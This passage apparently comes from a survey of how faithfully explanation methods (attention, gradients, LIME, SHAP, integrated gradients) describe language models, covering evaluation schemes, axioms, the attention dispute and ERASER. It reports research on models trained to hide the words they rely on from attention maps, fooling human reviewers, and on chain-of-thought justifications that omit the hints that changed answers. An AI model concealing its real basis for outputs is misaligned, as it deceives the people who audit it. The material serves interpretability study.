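Where tests did exist, they were often hard to compare. Lyu and colleagues distinguish six kinds.

| Kind of evaluation | What it checks | Recommendation |
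|---|---|---|
| Axiomatic | Whether a method meets conditions that any faithful explanation should meet | Recommended |
| Predictive power | Whether the explanation makes the model's outputs easier to predict | Recommended if the prediction comes from the explanation itself or from another model, but not if it comes from people |
| White-box (known-answer tests) | Whether the explanation finds the basis of an output that researchers already know | Recommended |
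| Perturbation-based | Whether removing the words that the explanation ranks highest changes the output most | Not recommended, but usable with caution |
| Robustness | Whether similar inputs with similar outputs get similar explanations | Rejected as a test of faithfulness |
| Human perception | Whether the explanation matches human intuition | Rejected, because it measures only plausibility |

They suggest combining several of the recommended kinds, because many of these tests can refute a method but cannot confirm that it is faithful.

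These recommendations weaken much of the survey's positive evidence. For backpropagation-based methods, most of that evidence comes from perturbation tests. One of these methods, layerwise relevance propagation, passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer while keeping the total constant. Deleting the words it ranked highest reduced a text classifier's performance faster than deleting words in the order given by plain gradients or in random order. Lyu and colleagues conclude that layerwise relevance propagation is the more faithful method, although they do not recommend this kind of test.

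The evidence for two counterfactual methods is also limited. Anchors looks for the smallest set of words that keeps the output unchanged. It beat LIME at helping people predict a model's outputs, but Lyu and colleagues' recommendation excludes tests with human predictors. DiffMask, which trains a small classifier to decide which words to mask, beat several other methods on a recommended white-box test, but only on artificial tasks.

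The negative findings are more secure, because one clear counterexample is enough to show that a method sometimes fails. For instance, guided backpropagation, a gradient variant, produces almost the same heatmap whichever label an image classifier predicts.

### Other surveys of explanation methods

In 2019, Belinkov and Glass reviewed methods for analysing language-processing networks, with an emphasis on what knowledge a model encodes. Lyu and colleagues leave that topic out of their own review and refer readers to the 2019 one. In 2020, Danilevsky and colleagues reviewed explanations of model outputs and classified them along five axes. Lyu and colleagues wanted to refine that classification and put more emphasis on faithfulness.

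Later surveys organised the field differently. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2022) sorted post-hoc methods by how they present explanations to people, for instance through important words, similar examples or sentences. Zhao and colleagues (2024) separated methods for models fine-tuned for one task from methods for models that users prompt. In *Explainability in Practice*, Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) objected that the standard surveys catalogue techniques without regard to the setting in which someone has to decide whether to trust an explanation. They organised their own survey around seven areas of use, including medicine, finance and human resources, and proposed evaluating explanations in two tiers, with technical measures for all areas and further checks for each one.

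Palikhe and colleagues sort 24 methods by the architecture of the model, with eight each for encoders, decoders and models that combine the two. Like Lyu and colleagues, they count agreement with human-marked words as plausibility. However, their tests of faithfulness include two measures of consistency:

- *Model consistency* compares an explanation method's scores for a model with its scores for a smaller model that researchers have trained to imitate it. Treating agreement as faithfulness assumes that models with similar outputs reason in similar ways, which is close to the assumption that Lyu and colleagues reject with their example of sorting algorithms.
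- *Input consistency* compares the scores before and after researchers replace some words in a way that leaves the output unchanged. This is the robustness test that Lyu and colleagues advise against.

A method that gives stable scores would therefore earn credit for faithfulness from Palikhe and colleagues, but not from Lyu and colleagues.

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider subject, with explainability as one of nine topics. It too treats evaluating plausibility separately from evaluating faithfulness, and it lists the faithfulness of explanations based on raw input features as an open problem.

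These surveys cover chain of thought as one part of a larger subject, and they differ on how far to trust it as an explanation. Palikhe and colleagues list chain-of-thought prompting among the explanation methods because, they say, it exposes the model's intermediate steps. Mohammadi and colleagues are much more doubtful. They argue that if such reasoning is unfaithful, it cannot serve as an explanation of high-stakes decisions, and they call checking the faithfulness of model-written explanations "the central problem for trustworthy AI deployment". A position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations, partly because a model's output varies from run to run and asking for an explanation can lower the model's accuracy.

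### What a literature review cannot establish

None of these surveys can show how faithful a method is, because the studies they review used different tests, models and tasks. Their results can't be pooled the way medical reviewers pool trials that measured the same outcome. Lyu and colleagues report that counterfactual methods have mostly outperformed earlier ones on predictive-power and white-box tests. This is encouraging, but it combines separate comparisons, each with its own set of competing methods.

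An untested method may still be faithful. For example, SHAP's approximation may preserve the faithfulness of Shapley values even if nobody has checked. Lyu and colleagues do not say how many of the 110 methods lack a test, so "many" could mean a third or nearly all. Since most of the experiments involved classifying a text or picking out a passage, their results may not apply to models that write long answers.

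Reviewers can also pass on mistakes, such as the doubtful link to the 1985 logic book, or introduce their own. In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues added biasing hints to prompts. The best-known result was that hints towards wrong answers often led models to give those answers and justify them without mentioning the hints. Mohammadi and colleagues, however, write that the models often gave correct answers with reasoning that ignored the hints. The best-known result is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, because the hints had changed the answers.

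Some surveys also assess methods their own authors developed. Lyu led the 2023 paper on Faithful CoT, in which a model writes its reasoning partly as computer code and a separate program runs the code to get the answer. In their survey, Lyu and colleagues write that this method and similar ones guarantee that the reasoning faithfully explains how the model derives the answer. This claim is reasonable for the step from code to answer, but they acknowledge that how the model comes to write the code remains opaque.

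### Surveys of mechanistic interpretability

Researchers who study the internal parts of networks have their own surveys. Bereska and Gavves (2024) focused on uses in AI safety, while Rai and colleagues (2024) wrote an introduction for beginners, organised by research task. The most recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), covered work up to mid-2026.

Barez and colleagues count research as mechanistic if it examines the inside of a network and establishes cause and effect by intervening there. They discuss LIME, SHAP and gradients only briefly, because these methods identify which inputs matter but not how the network uses them. They consider these methods useful for debugging and a first look at a problem, but different methods can give very different explanations of the same output, and some explanations hardly change when the network's weights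 change.

Lyu and colleagues classify neuron interventions in the same family as LIME. They treat the result of an intervention as an explanation that still needs to be tested, whereas mechanistic researchers usually test explanations by intervening.

Even so, Barez and colleagues have much the same complaint as Lyu and colleagues. They write that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results seem intuitively plausible, and pay more attention to whether people can understand an explanation than to whether it is faithful. They add that researchers often report hand-picked examples, leave out failures and do not compare their methods with simple baselines. In response, they propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

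- *Attribution faithfulness* is how well the importance scores for internal parts match the measured effects of intervening on those parts.
- *Completeness* is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for.
- *Stability* is whether the findings survive changes that should not matter, such as a new random seed or a paraphrased prompt.
- *Causal validity* is whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and whether intervening on them leaves other behaviours alone.
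- *Human interpretability* is whether people can understand the explanation and use it.

Barez and colleagues concede that other formulas might work equally well, that any threshold for success is somewhat arbitrary, and that large studies may lack the resources to run all five evaluations. Current circuits would not receive a full score. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for this range.

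### Shared tests and shifting terms

Several of these measures closely resemble the ones in the surveys of explanation methods, but the names and the scales have changed. The closest match is between removing words and disabling internal parts. For a rationale $r$ taken from an input $x$, Palikhe and colleagues give the standard definitions

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

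where $m$ is the probability of the label that the model predicted for $x$, and $x \setminus r$ is the input without the rationale. For a set of internal parts $S$, Barez and colleagues define

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{full model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{all but } S \text{ replaced})}{M(\text{full model})},$$

where $M$ measures the behaviour, averaged over many prompts, and "replaced" means that reference values have taken the place of the parts' activations.

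Suppose a classifier gives the film review a probability of 0.98 for positive. The probability is 0.60 without "great" and "love", and 0.95 with those two words alone. The rationale then has a comprehensiveness of 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0.03. That sufficiency is very good, because a low value means that the probability falls little when only the rationale is kept. Suppose also that a circuit's behaviour measures 4.0 in the full model, 1.0 with the circuit replaced and 3.0 with everything else replaced. The circuit's necessity and sufficiency are both 0.75, and higher values are better for both of these measures.

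Studies of words can also use different scales. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a version of sufficiency that gives one point when the top-ranked words alone lead to the original label, and none otherwise. A sufficiency of 0.9 is therefore very good on that scale but very poor on the standard one, where lower scores are better.

Lyu and colleagues describe simulatability as a common measure of faithfulness. It is an observer's accuracy in predicting the model's outputs with the explanation, minus the accuracy without it. Barez and colleagues use the same subtraction, with people as the observers, but they call it "explanation utility" and treat it as a measure of human interpretability. This fits Lyu and colleagues' doubts about human observers, who may predict poorly because they cannot understand a faithful explanation.

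Barez and colleagues treat stability as a separate dimension from faithfulness. One of their measures compares an intervention's effect across paraphrases of a prompt. The score is 1 if the effect is always the same and 0 if the effects cancel out on average. A low score may only mean that the network processes different wordings differently, which is why Lyu and colleagues reject such tests for local explanations. But researchers usually present a circuit as the mechanism for a whole task, and that claim is too broad if the circuit's effect disappears when the wording changes, whatever the cause.

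The new framework lacks two of the three kinds of test that Lyu and colleagues recommend. It does not test methods against axioms or against models whose workings researchers already know. Its measures of attribution faithfulness and causal validity all depend on interventions in the model under study.

"Completeness" has also changed its meaning. In integrated gradients, it means that the scores add up to a total set by the formula, so it is not evidence that the individual scores are right. A circuit can be more or less complete, and researchers have to measure how complete it is.

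Barez and colleagues use "faithful" in two senses. They report that researchers often call a circuit faithful if it is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, but their own framework places those properties under causal validity and reserves "attribution faithfulness" for the accuracy of importance scores. A method's scores for ten attention heads might match the heads' measured effects exactly, even though the ten heads together reproduce only half of the behaviour. The explanation would then be faithful only in the second sense. Tests for both senses take the measured effect of an intervention as the truth about the network. Lyu and colleagues object to doing this in tests that remove words, because it makes one explanation method the standard for judging the others.

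## Axioms, counterexamples and the dispute over attention

Researchers can judge an explanation method without relying on another one by first stating axioms, which are requirements that every faithful explanation must meet, and then looking for violations. Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients from axioms because they had lost confidence in experiments. They could not devise a test that showed whether an odd result came from the unnatural inputs an experiment creates, a badly behaved model or a bad explanation. Lyu and colleagues regard such axioms as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, so passing every test increases confidence in a method without proving it faithful.

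### The axioms behind integrated gradients

Let $A_i(F, x, x')$ be the score that a method gives feature $i$ for the output of model $F$ on input $x$, relative to a baseline $x'$. The main axioms are:

- *Sensitivity.* If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(F, x, x') \neq 0$.
- *Implementation invariance.* If $F(z) = G(z)$ for every input $z$, then $A_i(F, x, x') = A_i(G, x, x')$ for every feature $i$.
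- *Completeness.* $\sum_i A_i(F, x, x') = F(x) - F(x')$.

The plain gradient fails sensitivity on the earlier toy network, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, where it gives the only feature a score of zero at $x = 2$. Integrated gradients always satisfies sensitivity. Its formula multiplies each feature's score by $x_i - x'_i$, so a feature that has not changed scores zero. If only one feature differs, completeness therefore requires its score to equal the whole change in the output.

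Implementation invariance is more contentious. DeepLift, a method that compares each internal value of a network with its value on the baseline, violates it, and so does layerwise relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with two small networks, which for inputs of zero or more compute

$$f = \max(0,\; x_1 - 1 - x_2), \qquad g = \max(0,\; \max(0, x_1 - 1) - x_2).$$

The two networks, $f$ and $g$, always give equal outputs. At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, both outputs are 1. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks, but DeepLift gives 1.5 and −0.5 for $f$ and 2 and −1 for $g$. In $f$, the final step turns a change of 2 (from −1 to 1) into a change of 1, so DeepLift halves the inputs' contributions of 3 and −1. In $g$, an earlier step has already reduced the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 2, and the final step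 leaves both contributions unchanged.

Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect, since training could produce either version by chance. Lyu and colleagues reject the axiom because of their sorting example, in which two algorithms return the same lists but work differently. The objection also applies to $f$ and $g$, because $g$ applies a threshold to $x_1$ before $x_2$ enters the computation and $f$ does not. DeepLift's scores differ because the method follows those steps. If faithfulness concerns the process inside the network, implementation invariance is an odd requirement, since a method that satisfies it cannot distinguish two processes that compute the same function. SHAP and SmoothGrad satisfy the axiom, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023).

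The axioms also do not single out one method. Sundararajan and colleagues add that a feature must score zero if the function does not depend on it, and that the scores for a weighted sum of two models must equal the same weighted sum of each model's scores. A theorem from the economics of cost sharing then leaves only methods that add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, and the straight path is the only one that always treats interchangeable features alike. But Shapley values, which average over many paths, satisfy all these axioms too, and the two methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero and the input $(1, 3)$, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley value of each feature is 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution*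 (2026) also notes that the proofs in favour of integrated gradients fix the class of methods and the path in advance.

### Random weights and shifted inputs

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the learned weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and produced new heatmaps at each stage. The maps changed for plain gradients and for GradCAM, which marks the image regions that matter most to a late layer. The maps from guided backpropagation did not change, even when all the weights were random.

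Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the result as close to an edge detector. An edge detector would draw the outline of a bird for any network, even though the outline looks like a good explanation for the label "bird". Lyu and colleagues find the random-weights check more sensible than implementation invariance, because random weights change the network's outputs. However, the plain gradient passes this check and fails sensitivity, so passing is weak evidence of faithfulness. The result can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) presents custom tasks on which guided backpropagation and plain gradients do equally well in modified versions of the check.

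Lyu and colleagues describe a test that Kindermans and colleagues (2019) proposed. It adds a constant to every input, including the training data, without changing the model's decisions, so the explanation should stay the same. Suppose a model computes $2x$ and the input is 0.5. After a shift of 1, the equivalent model computes $2(x - 1)$ and the input is 1.5. The output is still 1 and the gradient is still 2, but the gradient times the input rises from 1 to 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also rises from 1 to 3, and stays at 1 only if the baseline shifts with the data.

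Scores of this kind therefore depend on the choice of baseline, which is a practical problem for text because the usual baseline, a vector of zeros, doesn't correspond to any real word. Sundararajan and colleagues defend this baseline by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

### Why stability is a poor test

Other tests require similar explanations for similar inputs. The earliest versions did not check whether the model's outputs were also similar, so a method could fail for accurately describing an erratic model. Later versions compare only inputs with similar outputs, but correct explanations can still fail. In the toy network above, the inputs 0.99 and 1.01 have outputs of 0.99 and 1, yet the gradient drops from 1 to 0. Both gradients are correct, because a slight increase in the input raises the output at 0.99 but not at 1.01. An explanation that always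 highlights the first word of a text would pass because it is perfectly stable, even though it has nothing to do with the model.

Real models can also change their reasoning without changing their answer. Lyu and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ju and colleagues in which models that select rationales gave the same label to sentences with similar meanings but reasoned differently about them. So when an explanation is unstable, the test cannot show whether the explanation is wrong or the model's reasoning changed. Adding noise to word vectors avoids the need for synonyms, but the new vectors may not correspond to any word.

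### The case against attention

In 2019 several groups looked for counterexamples to the claim that attention weights explain a model's output. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and update an internal state after each one. The most common type, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so its state at each word can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these states, and a classifier uses the average to predict a label.

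Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, expected faithful attention weights to agree with other measures of importance, and different weights to lead to different outputs. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the BiLSTM's attention had an average tau of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leave-one-out. On a task that separated baseball from hockey posts, the averages with gradients were only 0.08 and 0.13 for the two classes. In a simpler network that processed each word on its own before averaging, the IMDB figure rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace therefore suspected that the BiLSTM's recurrent states, which mix information from many words, caused the low agreement.

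In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients as ground truth, and they acknowledged that many irrelevant words could artificially lower Kendall's tau, their measure of agreement between word rankings. But this noise should also have lowered the tau between gradients and leave-one-out, and on nearly all the datasets those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out.

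Jain and Wallace tested whether different attention weights would change a model's output by altering only the weights and keeping the hidden states fixed. First they shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. Then they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". They found alternative weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same output of 0.01, and shuffling changed that output by a median of 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words seem to decide the positive cases and shuffling the weights changed the output considerably.

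Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding standard, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the states entering the attention layer by importance, regardless of how those states relate to individual words. Their models classified questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten possible labels. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted label changed.

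Removing the state with the highest attention weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but it left the label unchanged in the vast majority of cases. Serrano and Smith then removed states one after another until the label changed, either in order of attention or in order of the gradient with respect to each weight. In all 16 models that mixed information between words or sentences, the cases where the gradient order changed the label sooner were at least 1.6 times as common as those where the attention order did. In models without such mixing, attention generally did as well as gradients or better. Even with the better orderings, they often had to remove a large share of the text before the label changed, so a short list of highlighted words would not have explained the decision.

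### The case for attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by the evidence from low correlations but not by the evidence from altered weights. Jain and Wallace had bypassed the trained component that computes attention weights, so no actual model had produced the alternatives. Their search also had a lot of freedom, because the classifier reduces an IMDB review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single number that many different weightings can reproduce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers an explanation, not the only one, so the existence of another does not make it false.

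In "Attention is not not Explanation", Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own. The simplest gave every word equal weight and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. On a news task, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the model hardly needed attention and the task could not help settle the dispute. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. Attention on the negative diabetes cases already varied a lot between these models, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less remarkable.

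Next they trained a rival model to imitate the original's outputs with different attention. For each text its training minimised

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where the first term is the difference between the two models' outputs, the second rewards a difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. On IMDB, one such rival had an F1 of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. The distance between their attention weights averaged 0.615 on a scale that ends at 0.693. This answers much of Wiegreffe and Pinter's own objection, since the alternative weights now came from a trained model.

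The fourth test favoured the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a simple classifier that looked at each word in isolation, and gave it fixed attention weights from different sources. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST film reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
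| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Rival model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat the rival's on every task except anaemia, where the two were nearly equal. Attention had evidently learned which words are informative. But the scores measure success against the correct labels, which Jacovi and Goldberg rightly exclude from tests of faithfulness, since a word can be useful for the task even if the original model did not rely on it.

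The counterexamples may also be limited to classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that an attempt to train similar counterexample models for question answering and natural language inference did not produce different attention weights.

### Models that hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep their attention off particular words while still using them. They added a penalty to the training objective,

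$$R = -\lambda \log\Bigl(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Bigr),$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide and the sum is their share of the attention. In one task the label was the gender of the person in a biography, which the researchers had assigned from the pronouns alone. A simple model with no mixing between words put 99.2 percent of its attention on the pronouns and was always right. With the penalty, the share fell to 0.8 percent and accuracy only to 99.2 percent. The same kind of model reached just 66.8 percent when it could not see the pronouns, so the penalised model must have been using them.

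Recurrent models could move the information to neighbouring words. Models that could not do this tended to enlarge the vectors of the hidden words instead. A weight of 0.01 on a vector 50 times as long contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on the original vector. The trick failed for the simple model when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to film reviews and hid the review itself. Its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 percent, no better than guessing. But the trick worked for a classifier that used gender to tell surgeons from other physicians, and people who saw the manipulated attention maps believed that the model ignored gender.

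Jacovi and Goldberg trace much of the dispute to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace, working on one text at a time, relied on the prediction assumption, that a model which decides similarly on similar inputs has reasoned similarly. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, that models with the same predictions reason alike, so they wanted a complete rival model. Serrano and Smith's removals depend on the linearity assumption, that parts of the input contribute independently. All three assumptions are doubtful. A rival with different attention may be a model that works differently, just as two sorting algorithms can produce the same list by different steps. The pronoun experiment needs none of these assumptions, because the design of the task guarantees what the model used.

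That experiment established that a model can use a word even when it gives that word a low attention weight. Wiegreffe and Pinter also conceded that the rival attention weights they found should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation. How informative an ordinary model's weights are has to be tested for each model and task, and they have been most informative in simple networks that do not mix information between words. Serrano and Smith warned that models with many attention heads in many layers, such as transformers, might behave differently.

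### What attribution scores provably cannot show

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) gave a general proof, where earlier work had offered single counterexamples. They consider a user who wants to infer from a feature's score how a small change in that feature would affect the output. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher credit score would help. The proof covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

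Suppose the user has to decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Specificity is the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each taken for the least favourable model. The theorem states that any rule based on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

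A coin toss, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input, which may be far apart. For example, two models might each have a single feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The first model's output stays at 0 until $x = 1$ and then rises to 1 at $x = 2$. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 2$. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Yet slightly increasing the feature from its input value raises the first output and lowers the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both.

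The proof requires the baseline to include values outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. It also requires continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues say the result extends to discrete features with more than a few values. Finally, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear functions further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Because the theorem concerns the least favourable model in that class, it does not show that the scores are uninformative for a particular trained network.

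Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments, with ten networks for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of them. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. Bilodeau and colleagues did not test text, where the question is different because a word is either present or absent and cannot be increased slightly.

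Despite the theorem, the scores still divide up the difference between the output and the baseline output, as completeness requires, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions about small changes. Most attribution methods correctly describe linear models, and the plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. Users can also skip the scores and query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for a ten-feature model whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 percent of cases where a 5 percent change in the features moves the output by over 1 percent, with no false alarms.

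## Removing words from the input

The most common test of feature attributions also relies on querying the model directly. Researchers delete the words that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the model's score for its original output falls. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. The test needs no human opinions or correct labels, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines, and it works on any classifier that accepts text. However, a text with missing words is a new input, and the model's response to it depends on more than which words were removed.

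### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave the test its standard form. For a rationale $r$ taken from a text $x$, comprehensiveness is $m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$ and sufficiency is $m(x) - m(r)$, where $m$ is the probability the model assigns to the label it originally predicted. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

An attribution gives every word a score, so someone has to decide how many words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues sometimes use the average length of the human rationales for the dataset. Their alternative is to average over several cut-offs, which gives the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a measure they adapted from 2016 work by Samek and colleagues on image classifiers. In its simplest version, for a text of $N$ words,

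$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_{1:i})\bigr],$$

where $r_{1:i}$ contains the $i$ highest-ranked words.

Suppose a classifier gives "This movie is great. I love it." a 0.98 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks the words from most to least important: "great", "love", "movie", "is", "this", "I", "it". The table shows invented probabilities of positive as words are removed one by one, starting with either the most or the least important.

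| Words deleted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

The drops from 0.98 average 0.39 in the first row and 0.11 in the second. An explanation that ranked the words in the opposite order would therefore have a comprehensiveness of only 0.11. This is also the original ranking's average sufficiency, because deleting words from the bottom of the list leaves only those at the top. DeYoung and colleagues take larger steps, using the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens, to compare texts of very different lengths.

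### The ERASER benchmark

ERASER is a benchmark, a shared collection of datasets and measures on which researchers can compare their methods. Its seven datasets all include rationales that people have marked. DeYoung and colleagues trained a classifier for each dataset and ranked its input tokens by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random. These are the comprehensiveness scores, averaged over the five cut-offs:

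| Dataset and task | Average tokens | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference: what a medical trial found | 4,761 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages | 3,583 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews: positive or negative | 774 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER: whether a source supports a claim | 327 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
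| MultiRC: whether an answer about a text is true | 303 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E: multiple-choice common sense | 28 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference. Attention was barely better than a random ranking on FEVER and MultiRC. On e-SNLI, the tokens with the most attention were worse than random ones at preserving the model's prediction. Yet attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, so a test of plausibility would have favoured it.

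The results for the two datasets with the longest texts mean little because those texts were too long for BERT, and the simpler networks that replaced it performed poorly, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47. ERASER also exempts two-network rationales from the test. DeYoung and colleagues considered them inherently faithful and compared them only with human rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg reject such exemptions in their fourth guideline, and their later work on signals hidden in word positions gives a good reason to do so.

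DeYoung and colleagues called their measures a starting point and said that how best to measure faithfulness was an open question. Many researchers have since treated comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the standard measures.

### When one word can replace another

Lyu and colleagues take an example from Wallace, Gardner and Singh (2020), the review "This movie is mediocre, maybe even bad." As with "great" and "love" in the earlier example, either "mediocre" or "bad" is enough to convey the reviewer's opinion, so masking only one will probably leave the predicted label negative.

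Suppose the classifier gives this review a 0.95 probability of being negative. The probability falls to 0.93 without "mediocre", 0.92 without "bad" and 0.50 without both. Deleting "movie" makes the sentence slightly odd and lowers the probability to 0.91. Leave-one-out then ranks "movie" first, with a score of 0.04, ahead of "bad" with 0.03 and "mediocre" with 0.02.

Comprehensiveness has the same problem when the rationale is short. The rationale "bad" scores 0.03 and the rationale "movie" scores 0.04, while "mediocre" and "bad" together score 0.45. But if the classifier gives its original prediction a probability of 0.94 from the word "bad" alone, "bad" has an almost perfect sufficiency of 0.01. The two scores lead to different conclusions because "bad" is enough for the prediction but not necessary. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves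 that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

AOPC is less vulnerable because it removes words cumulatively. A ranking that starts with "bad" and "mediocre" gets credit at the second step, when the probability falls to 0.50. But any ranking gets almost no credit at the first step, because deleting only one word leaves at least one of the two adjectives in place.

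### Inputs unlike the training data

Without its two key words, the film review reads "This movie is. I it." If a classifier was trained on complete reviews, its training data probably contained nothing like this. If the predicted probability of "positive" falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unusual text that remains.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the second effect can be. Their image classifier was 76.68 percent accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But a new classifier trained on images altered in this way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, and the original classifier failed mainly because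 it had not learned to classify such images. Lyu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for text, because one missing word can make a sentence ungrammatical, while one missing pixel hardly changes a picture.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that such inputs are a problem but find this argument too weak. They point out that, for one fixed model, removing the words is clearly what changed the output, and that asking what the model would have done if it had been used to gaps means asking about a different model. They object instead that the result depends on things nobody expects an explanation to reflect.

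They imagine a BERT model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To explain an output, a researcher replaces the word with a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and measures how much the output changes. Every explanation therefore depends on the model's output for a lone mask token, which never occurred in training. That output comes largely from the model's random starting weights and training settings. Suppose the model gives "great" a probability of 0.98. If it gives the mask token 0.90, "great" seems to contribute 0.08, but if it gives the mask token 0.30 after a different random start, "great" seems to contribute 0.68. Readers expect the score to reflect what the model learned about "great", so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms the explanation is not aligned.

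The method of removal also matters. Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and compared the loss of accuracy:

- deleting the token;
- replacing its vector with zeros;
- replacing it with the mask token;
- blocking all attention to it;
- averaging the model's outputs over words that a language model suggests for the gap.

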